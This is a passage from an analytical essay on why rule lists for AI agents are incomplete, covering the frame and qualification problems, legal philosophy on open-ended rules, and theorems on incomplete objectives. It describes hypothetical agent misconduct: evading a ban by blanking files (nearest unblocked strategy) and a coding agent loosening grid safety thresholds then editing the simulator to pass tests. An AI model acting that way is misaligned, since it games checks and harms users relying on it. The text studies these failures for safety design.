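The first robot made the same mistake as the robot with the spoon, and a causal rule about wagons and their loads would have prevented it. The other two had a different problem, which Jerry Fodor called "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". In the encyclopedia's account, a robot can assume that the rest of the world is unchanged only once it knows that it has revised every belief its action affects. Considering only what is relevant doesn't help unless the robot can tell what is relevant, and that depends on the situation. If a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, but if the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. Fodor held that anything the robot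 knows could turn out to be relevant, so no boundary drawn in advance would be safe.

Drew McDermott, who co-created the Yale shooting problem, replied that most AI programs already manage with a strategy of letting sleeping dogs lie. They update the facts that an action is known to change, without checking the rest. This is fast, but it repeats the first robot's mistake, because a program that updates only the cup's location and the cupboard's contents will still record the spoon in its old place.

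Another reply appeals to *bounded rationality*, the idea that a reasoner with limited time and memory can be rational without working everything out. People, such as novice chess players, overlook consequences they had the information to foresee, so it seems unfair to demand more of a robot. Fodor answered that this excuses a limit on what the robot considers but doesn't explain where to set it.

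Much of this dispute doesn't affect protection lists, because the user has already specified what is relevant. The agent can start from the entry about papers and work backwards, rather than find every consequence of emptying the cache. A paper prints differently if its text changes, if an image it uses disappears or if the typesetting program stops working. An image disappears if the agent deletes it or the folder it is in. The agent then checks whether its plan does any of those things. It can ignore the colour of the walls, because nothing on the list depends on it.

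A permission list gives no such starting point. Everything unlisted is supposed to stay the same, so an agent that takes the list literally has to trace every consequence of its actions, like the second robot. In a model with 200 fluents and written rules, this task is finite and a computer can do it quickly, but an agent on a real computer connected to the internet faces Fodor's question in full.

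Bounded rationality is also a weaker excuse here than in the debate about minds, because some of an agent's mistakes are permanent. A robot that overlooks the spoon can correct its records when it next sees the spoon, but an agent that stops checking one step too early and deletes the only copy of an image can't recover it by noticing the mistake later. It would make sense to check further ahead before permanent actions than before reversible ones.

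On the related question of how much to count as the result of a single action, Thielscher suggests including everything that happens until someone has a chance to intervene. Someone might catch the chair while it is still falling, so the fire alarm belongs to a later step. That cutoff would be too early for a list of what must not change, because the user may not print the paper for a month and could intervene at any time before then, but has no reason to.

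### What language models infer

Language-model agents usually have no written causal rules and must infer indirect effects from text and general knowledge. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) tests this on eight standard planning domains described in English. Each question gives a starting state and a sequence of 1, 10 or 19 actions, and asks about the result. Some questions include added laws that create indirect effects up to four levels deep. In the blocks domain, for example, a block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and "stable" if it is clear and on the table, so moving one block can change whether another is stable.

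Without the added laws, OpenAI's GPT-4o got between 67 and 88 per cent right on three kinds of open question: the properties of one object, the whole state and the effects of the last action. The table shows average scores on the same kinds of question with the laws added.

| Actions in the sequence | GPT-4o, open questions | o1-preview, open questions | GPT-4o, true or false | o1-preview, true or false |
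|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 25% | 81% | 86% |
| 10 | 0% | 23% | 57% | 79% |
| 19 | 0% | 8% | 57% | 71% |

The open questions require a complete list, so leaving out one fluent makes the answer wrong. GPT-4o often failed to mention the new fluents at all, although the description explained them. Handa and colleagues suspect that the original domains were in its training data and that it repeated the effects it had memorized. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview found most of the indirect effects but had particular trouble with fluents that were false.

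These numbers are rough, since the reported averages and standard errors imply that o1-preview answered only 38 open questions with the added laws and got seven right. Both models also date from 2024, and later ones reason far better, so the scores don't show what a current agent would miss. The gap between the two formats still suggests that a model that can usually say whether a particular block is stable may be unable to list everything that has changed. With a protection list, an agent has to answer the first kind of question once for each entry, but with a permission list it has to identify every change.

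*ProRAC* (2025), which has a language model work out the state of the world after each action, reports similar errors. When an action affected several objects, the model sometimes updated only some of them. It also sometimes changed objects unrelated to the action.

The model can read the rules in both of these tests, but in the next one it can't. *World of Workflows* (2026) tests agents in a realistic copy of a company's systems built on ServiceNow, a platform businesses use to manage requests, equipment and staff records. The copy contains more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which change other records automatically when an agent changes one. Across 234 tasks, leading models consistently failed to predict these knock-on changes. They broke explicit constraints without noticing, through actions that looked harmless, just as emptying the cache breaks a rule about papers.

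Better reasoning should help with the first two tests, but it can't reveal a business rule that the agent has never seen. Varzinczak describes someone who believes that buying a coffee never stops other people from using the machine. When the machine goes out of order right after the previous customer's purchase, that person has to revise the belief. Agents can learn hidden rules the same way, but when the effect is a deletion, the user may lose a file before the agent learns the rule. It is safer to read the rules first, or to try the action on a copy.

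## Exceptions that no list foresees

Varzinczak's coffee buyer also believes that it can buy a coffee whenever it has a token and a free hand and is near the button. This belief fails in a blackout, and it would also fail if a rusty arm got stuck, though no designer would think to write either exception into the rule. This is the qualification problem. It affects a list of what must not change because each entry is a rule with exceptions, and each precaution the agent takes to respect an entry works only under certain conditions.

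### A boat, a bridge and a potato

*Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1977) illustrates the problem with a rule about boats. If people load some things into a boat, propel it to another point on the shore and unload it, the things are then there. McCarthy called this rule "too rigid to be true", because the boat may have a leak or no oars. Adding those two exceptions doesn't finish the rule, since a critic can always think of another, such as McCarthy's example of a passing hawk that drops a cow turd onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat.

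In 1980 McCarthy used another boat example, an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river. Their rowboat seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone who hears the puzzle suggests walking half a mile upstream and using the bridge. The puzzle neither mentions a bridge nor rules one out. Once the questioner excludes bridges, he proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

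So the statement of the puzzle leaves out other ways to cross and things that could go wrong with the boat. A list of what must not change has similar gaps, because its author can't foresee every reason for violating an entry or everything that could make a precaution fail.

The best-known example is a potato in a car's tailpipe, which stops the engine from starting. Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, traces it to McCarthy through a paper by Ginsberg and Smith. Drivers don't check for potatoes, and making "no potato in the tailpipe" an ordinary precondition of starting the car would be a mistake, because a careful reasoner would then have to inspect the pipe before every trip. Thielscher adds that even an inspection wouldn't guarantee a clear pipe, since something could block it while the driver walks round to the door.

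### Assuming that nothing is abnormal

McCarthy's remedy was to refer to the exceptions collectively without listing them. A boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. If Ab(boat, *s*) means that something is abnormal about the boat in situation *s*, the rule becomes

at-river(boat, *s*) ∧ ¬Ab(boat, *s*) → can-cross(boat, *s*)

Separate sentences describe the problems the author knows about. A leaking boat is abnormal, for instance, and so is one without oars. Anyone can add more later without changing the rule. The program then applies circumscription, assuming that nothing is abnormal unless the facts require it. If the facts don't mention a leak, it concludes that the boat can cross. If someone then reports a leak, it withdraws the conclusion.

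McCarthy admitted that the rule "a tool can be used for its intended purpose unless something prevents it", taken literally, seems to assert only that the tool can be used unless it can't. The rule is useful in practice because it suggests making a plan that uses the tool. But the conclusion that the tool can be used is only as good as the program's search for relevant facts. Someone solving a puzzle can assume that nothing exists beyond what the puzzle and common sense imply, because that is the convention for puzzles. In life, McCarthy wrote, circumscription is "a rule of conjecture", so someone who met the six travellers at a real river would treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis.

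Simply minimising abnormality also produces a version of the Yale shooting problem. Suppose someone tries to put a potato in a car's tailpipe and then tries to start the engine. We expect the potato to go in and the engine to fail to start, which is one abnormality. But if something inexplicably keeps the potato out and the engine starts normally, that is also one abnormality, so minimisation gives no reason to prefer the expected outcome. Researchers call the unwanted outcomes *anomalous models*.

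Thielscher's *The Qualification Problem* gives an example in which assuming as few exceptions as possible leaves a robot unable to conclude that it can do anything. The robot has some glue and a block on a table. It should be able to move the block, or glue it down, but not move it after gluing it. Minimising exceptions allows a version of events in which the block is mysteriously stuck from the start, so the robot can neither move it nor glue it. The robot can conclude only what holds in every minimal version, and no single action is possible in all of them.

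Thielscher fixes this by treating abnormality as a fluent. The program assumes that nothing is abnormal at the start and that something becomes abnormal later only if an event causes it to. The potato causes the engine to fail, but nothing causes the insertion of the potato to fail, so the program rejects the second version. Causal rules had solved the suitcase latch problem in much the same way.

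An agent cleaning a full disk might need this repair. Suppose it pauses the backup program to save space and later deletes a paper, relying on the backup. With simple minimisation, it can't conclude that the backup has stopped, because the pause command might have failed for some unknown reason. With Thielscher's method, it can conclude that the backup has stopped and that its own action was the cause.

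Neither method supplies a cause that nobody has described. Thielscher allows for "miraculous" failures, which occur even though the agent has excluded every cause it can imagine, and has the program assume them only as a last resort. In notes from 1980, McCarthy suggested that the frame problem may be only the left ear of an elephant, and the qualification problem the elephant. Researchers have since combined solutions to the two problems, as Kartha's *A Circumscriptive Formalization of the Qualification Problem* (2001) does, but in 2021 Klassen and McIlraith called the qualification problem "perhaps still unsolved satisfactorily". The logic for withdrawing a conclusion works well enough, but a program can't know when to withdraw one until it learns of the exception.

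### Laws that add an effect or forbid an action

Some exceptions follow from laws the program already has. In *Possible Worlds and the Qualification Problem*, Ginsberg and Smith (1987) attach to each action the laws that could block it. In *State Constraints Revisited*, Lin and Reiter (1994) found at least two kinds of such laws. A *ramification constraint* adds an indirect effect to an action, while a *qualification constraint* makes the action impossible. Vo and Foo point out that a constraint's form doesn't show which kind it is.

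The same limit on storage capacity can block an action or cause something else to be deleted. Copying a file to a full disk fails, but when a browser saves a page to a full cache, it deletes an old page to make room.

McIlraith says there is no provably correct method for sorting laws automatically, and offers rules of thumb instead. Laws written as "if this, then that" usually add effects, and laws written as "not both" usually forbid actions. In McIlraith's power plant example, the pump can't be on while someone is filling the system by hand, so nobody can turn the pump on during manual filling. But "not both" is logically equivalent to "if the pump is on, nobody is filling by hand", which looks like a law that adds an effect. The logic alone therefore doesn't settle which kind of law it is, though the wording hints at what the law's author meant.

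Other researchers let the author state the choice outright. Baral's *Reasoning About Actions* proposes a language in which the author can give different behaviour to two constraints with the same logical form. *Modeling Complex Domains of Actions and Change* considers a rider on an animal that moves. The rider must be wherever the animal is, so either the rider moves too or the riding ends. To make the rider move too, the author writes that move as a direct effect of the action, although the constraint already implies it as an indirect one.

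A folder can't contain two files with the same name. If an agent moves a new draft.tex into a folder that already has one, this rule could mean either that the move fails or that the old file is removed. On Linux, the standard move command normally replaces the old file, but an option makes it keep the old file instead. An agent that expected the move to fail could therefore overwrite the old draft while believing it was safe.

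The method in *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) is more cautious. When an action's effects contradict the laws, it detects the contradiction and does not silently repair it. In the folder example, an agent using this method would report the name clash before doing anything to either file.

### Deleting files and trusting backups

Suppose the user with the full disk writes, "Do not delete files in this folder." Many text editors save a document by writing a new file and replacing the old one with it, so a literal reading would stop the agent from correcting a spelling mistake. Typesetting a paper produces auxiliary files, and sometimes the next run fails until someone deletes a damaged one. A co-author may have saved a list of passwords in the folder by accident. The user would want an exception in each case and could list all three, but later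 another case would come up that the list didn't cover.

Better wording removes some of these exceptions. "Every paper must keep its text" allows the editor to save and the agent to delete auxiliary files. But it also stops the agent from cutting a paragraph when a co-author asks, so that needs an exception too. If the entry allows any change that a co-author requests, it also allows changes from a request that the co-author sent to the wrong folder.

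Precautions can fail without anyone noticing. Weld and Etzioni's softbot is allowed to delete a file once it is backed up on tape. The backup protects the file only if the tape is readable, holds the latest version and is kept away from the original disk. A "backup" folder on the same disk is lost if the disk fails. If the tape is encrypted and the only key is on the disk, wiping the disk makes the tape useless. Some services that people use as backups also copy deletions, so removing a file in one place removes it everywhere.

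Thielscher distinguishes *strong* qualifications, which make an action impossible, from *weak* ones, which allow the action but prevent its usual effect. If the tape drive is unplugged, the copy command stops with an error, so the agent can detect that it has no backup. If the tape is worn, the command may finish normally and leave an unreadable copy. The second case is more dangerous because the agent then deletes the original.

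Vo and Foo make a related point about shooting. A bulletproof jacket prevents the death but not the shot, the noise or the emptying of the cartridge, so the condition that the target wears no such jacket applies only to the death. Similarly, a copy command can produce a file that has the right name and size but is unusable, and an agent that checks only the name and size will miss the failure. Comparing the file's contents with the original is a better test, but it won't reveal that somebody plans to reuse the copy's tape tomorrow.

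### The dilemma

These examples suggest an argument against relying on lists:

1. For most things on a user's list, there are some circumstances in which the user would want the agent to break the entry.
2. Nobody can write down all of those circumstances in advance.
3. So there will be cases in which the user wants an exception that the entry doesn't contain.
4. In such a case, the agent either applies the entry anyway or makes an exception on its own judgement.
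5. If it always applies the entry, it will sometimes refuse to do what everyone wants.
6. If it may make exceptions, the entry alone no longer guarantees that anything stays the same.

The first premise is false for some lists. A procedure that enrols students has no good reason to change their grades, so its frame clause can strictly forbid such changes without blocking anything useful. Program specifications work well partly because each one covers a small job that its author understands. The premise is much more plausible for an agent that works in someone's files for months.

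A strict entry that forbids too much makes the agent less useful, but it still limits side effects. Open-ended exceptions are worse because they remove that limit. For example, the agent might take "do not delete files in this folder, unless there is a good reason" as permission to delete them when the disk is full.

An entry with exceptions would be nearly as safe as a strict one if bad exceptions were rare, but their probability is hard to estimate. McCarthy rejected a similar appeal to probability because people assume the normal case before they have thought of bridges or sea monsters, let alone given them probabilities. That is too pessimistic for an agent with a record, since a company could count how often its agent made a bad exception in the last 10,000 sessions. But the count is little help in estimating the risk from kinds of exception that have never come up, which are the concern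 here.

A strict entry doesn't give a complete guarantee either, because the agent's predictions can still have exceptions even when the rule has none. Suppose the papers must survive without exception, and the agent moves them to an external drive that then fails. The agent followed the entry as far as it could tell, but its prediction that the papers would survive depended on the drive continuing to work, a condition nobody had written down.

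### Refusing, asking and ranking

An agent could accept step 5 and refuse whenever an entry in the list forbids the action. This works if refusing does little harm. If the agent won't delete the damaged auxiliary file, the user can do it in a few seconds. It works less well if the disk keeps filling up overnight and a co-author loses unsaved work. The agent also has to refuse because of a specific entry, not general doubt, or it would behave like a driver who inspects the tailpipe before every trip.

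Asking the user is usually better because nobody has to foresee the exception. The user decides when it comes up and the facts are available. For example, the agent might report that typesetting fails because of one damaged file and ask whether to delete it. The list entry still binds the agent unless a person lifts it.

The difficulty is knowing when to ask. An agent asks whenever a strict entry blocks an action, but a faulty precaution gives it no such prompt, since an agent that believes the tape is readable has no reason to ask about it. The user's answer also depends on what the agent reports. Someone asked "May I delete 40 files that are backed up?" will probably agree, because the question wrongly says the files are backed up.

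Ranking the rules in advance lets an agent resolve conflicts between them without asking the user at the time. Weld and Etzioni rank safety constraints above orders, and orders above tidiness. The user with the full disk could rank "never leave passwords where others can read them" above "do not delete files in this folder", which would settle the case of the co-author's password list. But a ranking resolves only conflicts between written rules. When a text editor needs to replace a file, no written rule conflicts with the ban on deleting files, so the ranking doesn't help.

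The ranking has exceptions too. If one of the papers quotes an old password in a footnote, the higher rule might lead the agent to delete the whole paper, when the user would want it to remove only the footnote or ask. A third rule could cover this, but the author would have to foresee the case, which the ranking was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Vehicles in the park

People routinely live with unfinished rules, and legal philosophers have argued about how. In a 1958 essay, *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart held that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of doubtful cases, which judges have to decide on other grounds.

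Lon Fuller replied in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review* with the example of local patriots who want to mount a fully working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man dozes upright at three in the morning while he waits for a delayed train. Another has settled down on a bench with a pillow and blanket but hasn't fallen asleep yet. Only the first man has slept in the station, but a judge who understood the law's purpose might well fine only the second. Fuller argued that people can't apply even the clear words of a rule without asking what the rule is for.

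Both kinds of case arise on the disk. "Delete" has a penumbra, since it isn't clear whether moving a paper to the recycle bin counts, or replacing its text with a blank page. A sharper definition can settle those cases. The damaged auxiliary file is more like Fuller's truck. Removing it is deletion by any definition, and the user would still allow it, so a sharper definition wouldn't help.

Hart later answered the second half of the dilemma in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he wrote that "a rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule". His example is someone who has promised to visit a friend but must look after a person who is dangerously ill. That is a good enough reason to break the promise, and nobody could list all such reasons, yet people are still bound by their promises.

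He was right that such a rule can guide people and give others grounds for complaint. An entry with open-ended exceptions can likewise make an agent treat deletion as needing a reason. But the user wanted a limit on what the agent will do, and the entry provides one only if the agent recognises the right exceptions and no others.

### Contracts with gaps

The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield applied this reasoning to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compare an agent's reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. Economists have long regarded contracts as *incomplete*, because the parties can't foresee every situation, can't describe some that they do foresee, and can't always prove to a court what happened.

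Contracts work anyway because they rest on a large body of law and custom. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the box-moving robot with a human worker whose contract mentions only boxes. The worker would walk around the vase, knowing that the employer would object, that other people would think badly of the damage, and that a court might read a duty of care into the contract. The robot has only the reward to guide it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers need to build agents that can fill gaps as people do, by drawing on the norms of the community around them.

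An agent built on a language model already knows some of what a list leaves out, because its training text contains a great deal about what people expect of an assistant. It probably doesn't need a list entry to know that family photos matter more than a browser cache. General norms are less help with local facts. The agent can't infer from them which of four drafts a research group regards as the real one, or that a "backup" folder is on the same disk as the originals.

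The worker also has reasons to comply, because an employer can dismiss or sue someone who breaks things, and the worker has a reputation to protect. An agent has no wages to lose. The company that sells it can lose customers or a lawsuit, which gives the company a reason to train it well, but that pressure works slowly and across many users, so it does little to stop an agent from causing damage in a particular case.

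In a contract dispute, someone other than the worker decides how to fill the gaps in the contract. An agent that fills the gaps in its own list makes that decision itself, and if its goal is to free disk space, it will favour whichever reading allows more deletion. A designer could give the decision to the user or to a second program that doesn't share the goal. The second program would still have to find exceptions that nobody had listed, but the goal wouldn't bias it towards finding them.

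Courts usually act after the damage, too. Contract law can tolerate gaps partly because money often makes up for a breach. A worker who breaks an ordinary vase can pay for it, but money can't restore the only copy of a paper. An agent can reasonably use its judgement about the cache, where a mistake slows some web pages. For the papers, the user is better off with a strict entry that only a person can lift, even if the agent then sometimes leaves a damaged auxiliary file in place until morning.

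## Things that matter but are missing from the list

A strict entry can protect the papers because the user thought of them and the agent has a term for them. Other things go unprotected either because the agent's model has no term for them, as when a file system has no field for "irreplaceable", or because nobody used the term it has, as when a user leaves the family photos off a protection list. Asking the user what else matters may lead them to add things they left out, but it doesn't give the agent a concept it lacks.

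### Fridgeons and grue

Fodor objected to the law of inertia on the grounds that how much an action changes depends on which properties one counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the property he invented to show this. A particle is a *fridgeon* at a given time if and only if Fodor's fridge is on at that time, so switching off the fridge changes every particle in the universe. If fridgeons count, it is no longer obvious that most actions leave most things unchanged.

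A program can state the fridge's effect on fridgeons concisely, so they cause no trouble for logic. The difficulty is explaining why "red" and "in the house" belong in a description of the world and "fridgeon" doesn't. In 1954, the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar puzzle about learning from experience. His word *grue* applies only to green things before some chosen date, and only to blue things after it. Every green emerald examined before the date is also grue. The evidence that all emeralds are green therefore seems to support equally well the claim that all emeralds are grue, which implies that they will be blue after that date.

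Suppose we call a file *cramped* if its disk is at least 90 per cent full. When the agent clears the browser cache, all 12 papers stop being cramped. A permission list that allows changes only to the cache would then forbid the task, because freeing enough space changes every file left on the disk. Nobody would add "cramped" to a file system, but some disk tools show each folder's share of the used space, which changes for every folder when one shrinks.

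A permission list covers every property in the vocabulary, so its author has to exclude properties like "cramped" or permit them one by one. A protection list doesn't have this problem, because nobody would put "cramped" on it.

### No term for a broken vase

A vocabulary that is too small limits both kinds of list. Klassen and colleagues explain that people have usually written a planning model and its goal together, so the model may describe only the effects that matter for the goal. If a model built for moving boxes has no fluent for a broken vase, the user can't directly forbid breaking it, even when the danger is obvious.

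A permission list doesn't help here. "Nothing may change except the box's position" rules out only changes that the model represents, and breaking the vase isn't one of them. The agent can knock the vase over and still pass any check against the list.

A coarse term can be as bad as a missing one. The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues describes a South Korean case in which a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and caught it. The permission "only dust may be removed" would not have protected her, since the robot classed her hair as dust. According to the survey, the problem emerged only once the product was in use in Asia.

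The survey gives three reasons why an agent may not know about such effects in advance: the effects are hard to identify before they happen, the agent may work in a different environment from the one its makers tested it in, and users' preferences differ. The survey also distinguishes detecting a change from knowing that it is unwelcome. A robot may detect the scratch it left on a wall without knowing that anyone minds. Its vocabulary already covers scratches, so adding an entry about them to the list would be enough.

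| Gap | Protection list | Permission list |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no term for the thing | Can't protect it | Can't protect it |
| The model has terms for trivial changes | No effect | May forbid the task |
| The author forgot the thing | Allows the damage | Forbids the damage |

One remedy is to give the planner a larger vocabulary of fluents. Klassen and colleagues expect some planning models learned from data to be general-purpose and to have very many fluents, perhaps including one for the vase. A planner could then detect side effects that its user never considered. But when a program learns its fluents from data such as camera images, it also has to learn the ones that describe damage. Klassen and colleagues therefore want such programs to learn more of an action's effects than one objective requires.

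Another remedy relies on the user's own vocabulary. Klassen and colleagues point to a 2012 method by Nguyen and others, in which a planner with incomplete information about the user's preferences produces several different plans and lets the user pick one. A user who sees that one route passes the vase can choose another, even if the planner's model doesn't include vases. Comparing plans takes more effort than many users will want to make, and they still have to notice the danger.

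### What happens to a value the objective leaves out

If the vocabulary can express something but the author forgot to list it, the damage depends on how the agent treats unlisted things. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021, first published in 2020) that, under certain conditions, leaving out even one thing the user values eventually makes the user arbitrarily badly off.

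In the model, a state *s* of the world is a list of *L* numbers, called attributes. The user's utility *U* is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, where *C* also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot receives an objective that depends on only *J* of the attributes, with *J* smaller than *L*, and over time it raises that objective as high as possible.

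Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and limited resources mean their squares can't add up to more than 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement. Those two start at 1 each and the others at 7 each, which uses all the resources (1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100).

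| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Robot's objective | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The user gains at first, because when revenue is scarce, adding a unit of it reduces diversity only a little. Beyond 5, the user loses more from each further unit than they gain, but the robot continues because its objective keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the robot could reduce one of those attributes further to get a little more of what its objective mentions.

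With a floor of zero, the user ends up only slightly worse off than at the start. The second theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. Suppose the first extra unit of revenue lowers well-being by 1 unit, the next by 3, the next by 5 and so on. Ten extra units then lower well-being by 100, a net loss of 90, and twenty lower it by 400, a net loss of 380. If well-being has no floor, the net loss can grow without limit.

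The theorem concerns the set of possible states whose utility is at least some level *u*. The set is *compact* if, roughly, going too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*. If the set is compact for every *u*, then any incomplete objective will eventually push utility down to any given *u* or below, provided some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds, so without compactness some incomplete objective does not have this effect. For instance, if well-being and revenue always traded one for one and the user valued them equally, the robot could convert all of one into the other without making the user worse off.

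Compactness is a reasonable assumption where returns diminish or costs rise, as they do for many things people value. The assumption that the robot never stops is more doubtful. An agent whose goal is to bring disk use below 90 per cent has no reason to continue at 89, but an agent that earns reward for every free gigabyte does.

The theorem still applies to a protection list with gaps, since fixing one attribute leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. But such a list can still help a lot when attributes cannot fall below a minimum. Suppose the recommendation system must hold well-being at 7 but diversity is unprotected. It ends with diversity at 0 and revenue and engagement at about 5.05 each, for a utility of 17.1. That is better than both the 14.1 it reaches without a list and the starting 16.

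### Holding the rest still, and changing the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove two positive results. One is that if the robot must keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, and its objective scores the mentioned attributes as the user would, then any gain in the objective is an equal gain for the user. The mentioned attributes act as a permission list. The proof is one line, because nothing the user cares about can change without being counted in the objective.

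How much the user gains depends on whether there are unused resources. In the example above there are none, so the robot can't improve anything while diversity and well-being are held at 7. If those two had started at 5 each, the robot could have raised revenue and engagement from 1 to 5 each, increasing utility from 12 to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a set of attributes that is presumably large and unknown.

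In the other result, the user can replace the objective at regular intervals. At each check, the user names the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they consume. At the start of the example, those are revenue and engagement. The robot trades diversity and well-being for them, and the user stops it or changes the objective before the trade starts to lower utility. Utility rises at every step as long as the checks are frequent relative to the robot's speed and the attributes aren't all equally worth increasing. The robot must also be *efficient*, meaning that it never destroys anything without getting something for it. If it isn't, the user can rule out a loss only by switching it off immediately.

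Combining the two results gives the best outcome. At each check, the user lets the robot change only two attributes, the one most worth increasing and the one least worth increasing. Starting from values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, the robot first evens out revenue and diversity at 5 each, which raises utility to 18. It then does the same for engagement and well-being, which raises utility to 20, the maximum. A two-entry permission list that the user keeps revising therefore does better than any fixed objective with two entries. But the user must know at each check how much all four attributes matter, including those that were too hard to write into the objective.

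### How much information an objective must carry

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how many bits of information about the designer's wishes an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, defined as entire future sequences of observations, and not the actions that lead to them.

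One definition of catastrophe relies on a comparison with two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing, like a robot with an untrained network, falls over and does neither good nor harm. An agent that understands the world perfectly but maximises an objective unrelated to anyone's wishes may rearrange the world completely, with results worth about zero to the designer. A catastrophe is any result below a threshold *t* set between these two levels.

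Let *b* be the average value that the second agent achieves, plus half a standard deviation. Let *p* be the highest chance, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about that one outcome on purpose, averaged over the environments it might find itself in. To stay above the threshold on average, the objective must carry at least

(1/*p*) × [*t* log₂(*t*/*b*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *b*))]

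bits. The part in square brackets grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/*p* is there because the chosen outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the objective has to rank many alternatives as well.

If *t* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.001, the brackets come to about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the objective needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But picking out some safe outcome takes a terabyte only if hardly any outcomes are safe. The brackets would reach that size only if *b* were a decimal with trillions of zeros after the point.

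The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. People's wishes aren't like that, and lists depend on one entry covering many outcomes. For example, "the papers must survive" rules out every future in which the papers are gone. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which all outcomes in a group have the same value but the values of different groups are independent. The formula is the same, except that *p* is now the chance of reaching a group. They argue that *p* could still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

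That argument is weaker for a permission list. Suppose one group contains all the futures in which the agent has changed nothing outside its permissions. An agent can nearly always reach that group, by doing nothing if necessary, so *p* is close to 1 and the bound falls to about 4 bits with the values above. The bound is a serious difficulty for an objective that must rank whole futures from scratch, but it gives little reason to doubt an instruction to keep most of the present state as it is.

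### The argument that a list has no simple core

Supporters of impact measures argue more directly against listing bad effects, because which effects are bad and which things are important depend on the details of human values. Someone who knows that papers, vases and cats are on the list can't deduce that hedges belong there too, so a person has to think of each missing item. "Change as little as possible" might be a single simple idea, which a system could learn from a manageable number of examples and then apply to things nobody had mentioned. A protection list also goes out of date if, for example, the agent later gains access to the building's heating and the list has no entry for it.

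When an entry blocks the agent's preferred plan, the best plan still allowed is often a similar one that does much the same harm. AI safety researchers call this the *nearest unblocked strategy*. For example, if the user forbids deleting the papers, the agent might replace their text with blank pages. If the user forbids that too, the agent might move the papers to a temporary folder that the computer empties every night.

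Marklund and colleagues imagine a more serious case, in which a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective depends on the number of power cuts and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. They accept that a designer can usually rule out any particular failure after identifying it, but object that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance.

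An entry about a result, such as "every paper must keep its text and stay on this disk", rules out deletion, blank pages and the nightly clear-out. The agent can then harm only what the entry doesn't mention, such as the figures. The problem of missing entries is therefore worst for lists of forbidden commands, but it remains for lists of protected fluents.

How well a list works also depends on how hard the agent searches. Suppose 1,000 plans would free enough space, ten of them destroy the papers, and the list blocks nine of those ten. An agent that looks for the plan freeing the most space will choose the tenth whenever it frees the most. Weld and Etzioni's planner stops at the first acceptable plan. If it considered plans in random order, it would choose the harmful one about once in 991 tasks. That is a large improvement, but over 1,000 such tasks the chance of at least one disaster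 would still be about 64 per cent. The order isn't really random either, since deleting large files is among the first things anyone would try.

The incomplete-objective theorem weakens in the same way. In the recommendation example, a robot that stops anywhere between the first and third rows of the table leaves the user no worse off than at the start. Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can supply, some objective combined with some limit on the agent's optimisation does better than acting in ignorance, provided that some of the best ignorant policies turn out better than others. The proof doesn't show how large the gain is or how a designer could find the right limit. Marklund and colleagues also leave open whether systems that stop learning before deployment, as many AI systems do, behave as if they were maximising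 an objective.

Most of the argument fails against a permission list. The user only has to describe the changes that the task needs, not everything of value. If the agent gains access to the heating, it still isn't allowed to change it. An omission usually leaves the task unfinished, which is much better than losing the papers.

An agent can still exploit weaknesses in the entries themselves. A broad permission, such as one covering the whole cache folder, exposes any photos saved there, and an agent that searches hard is more likely to find such cases because deleting the photos frees more space. It may also favour harms that its vocabulary can't express, since they don't count as changes under any entry.

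### Asking which changes are allowed

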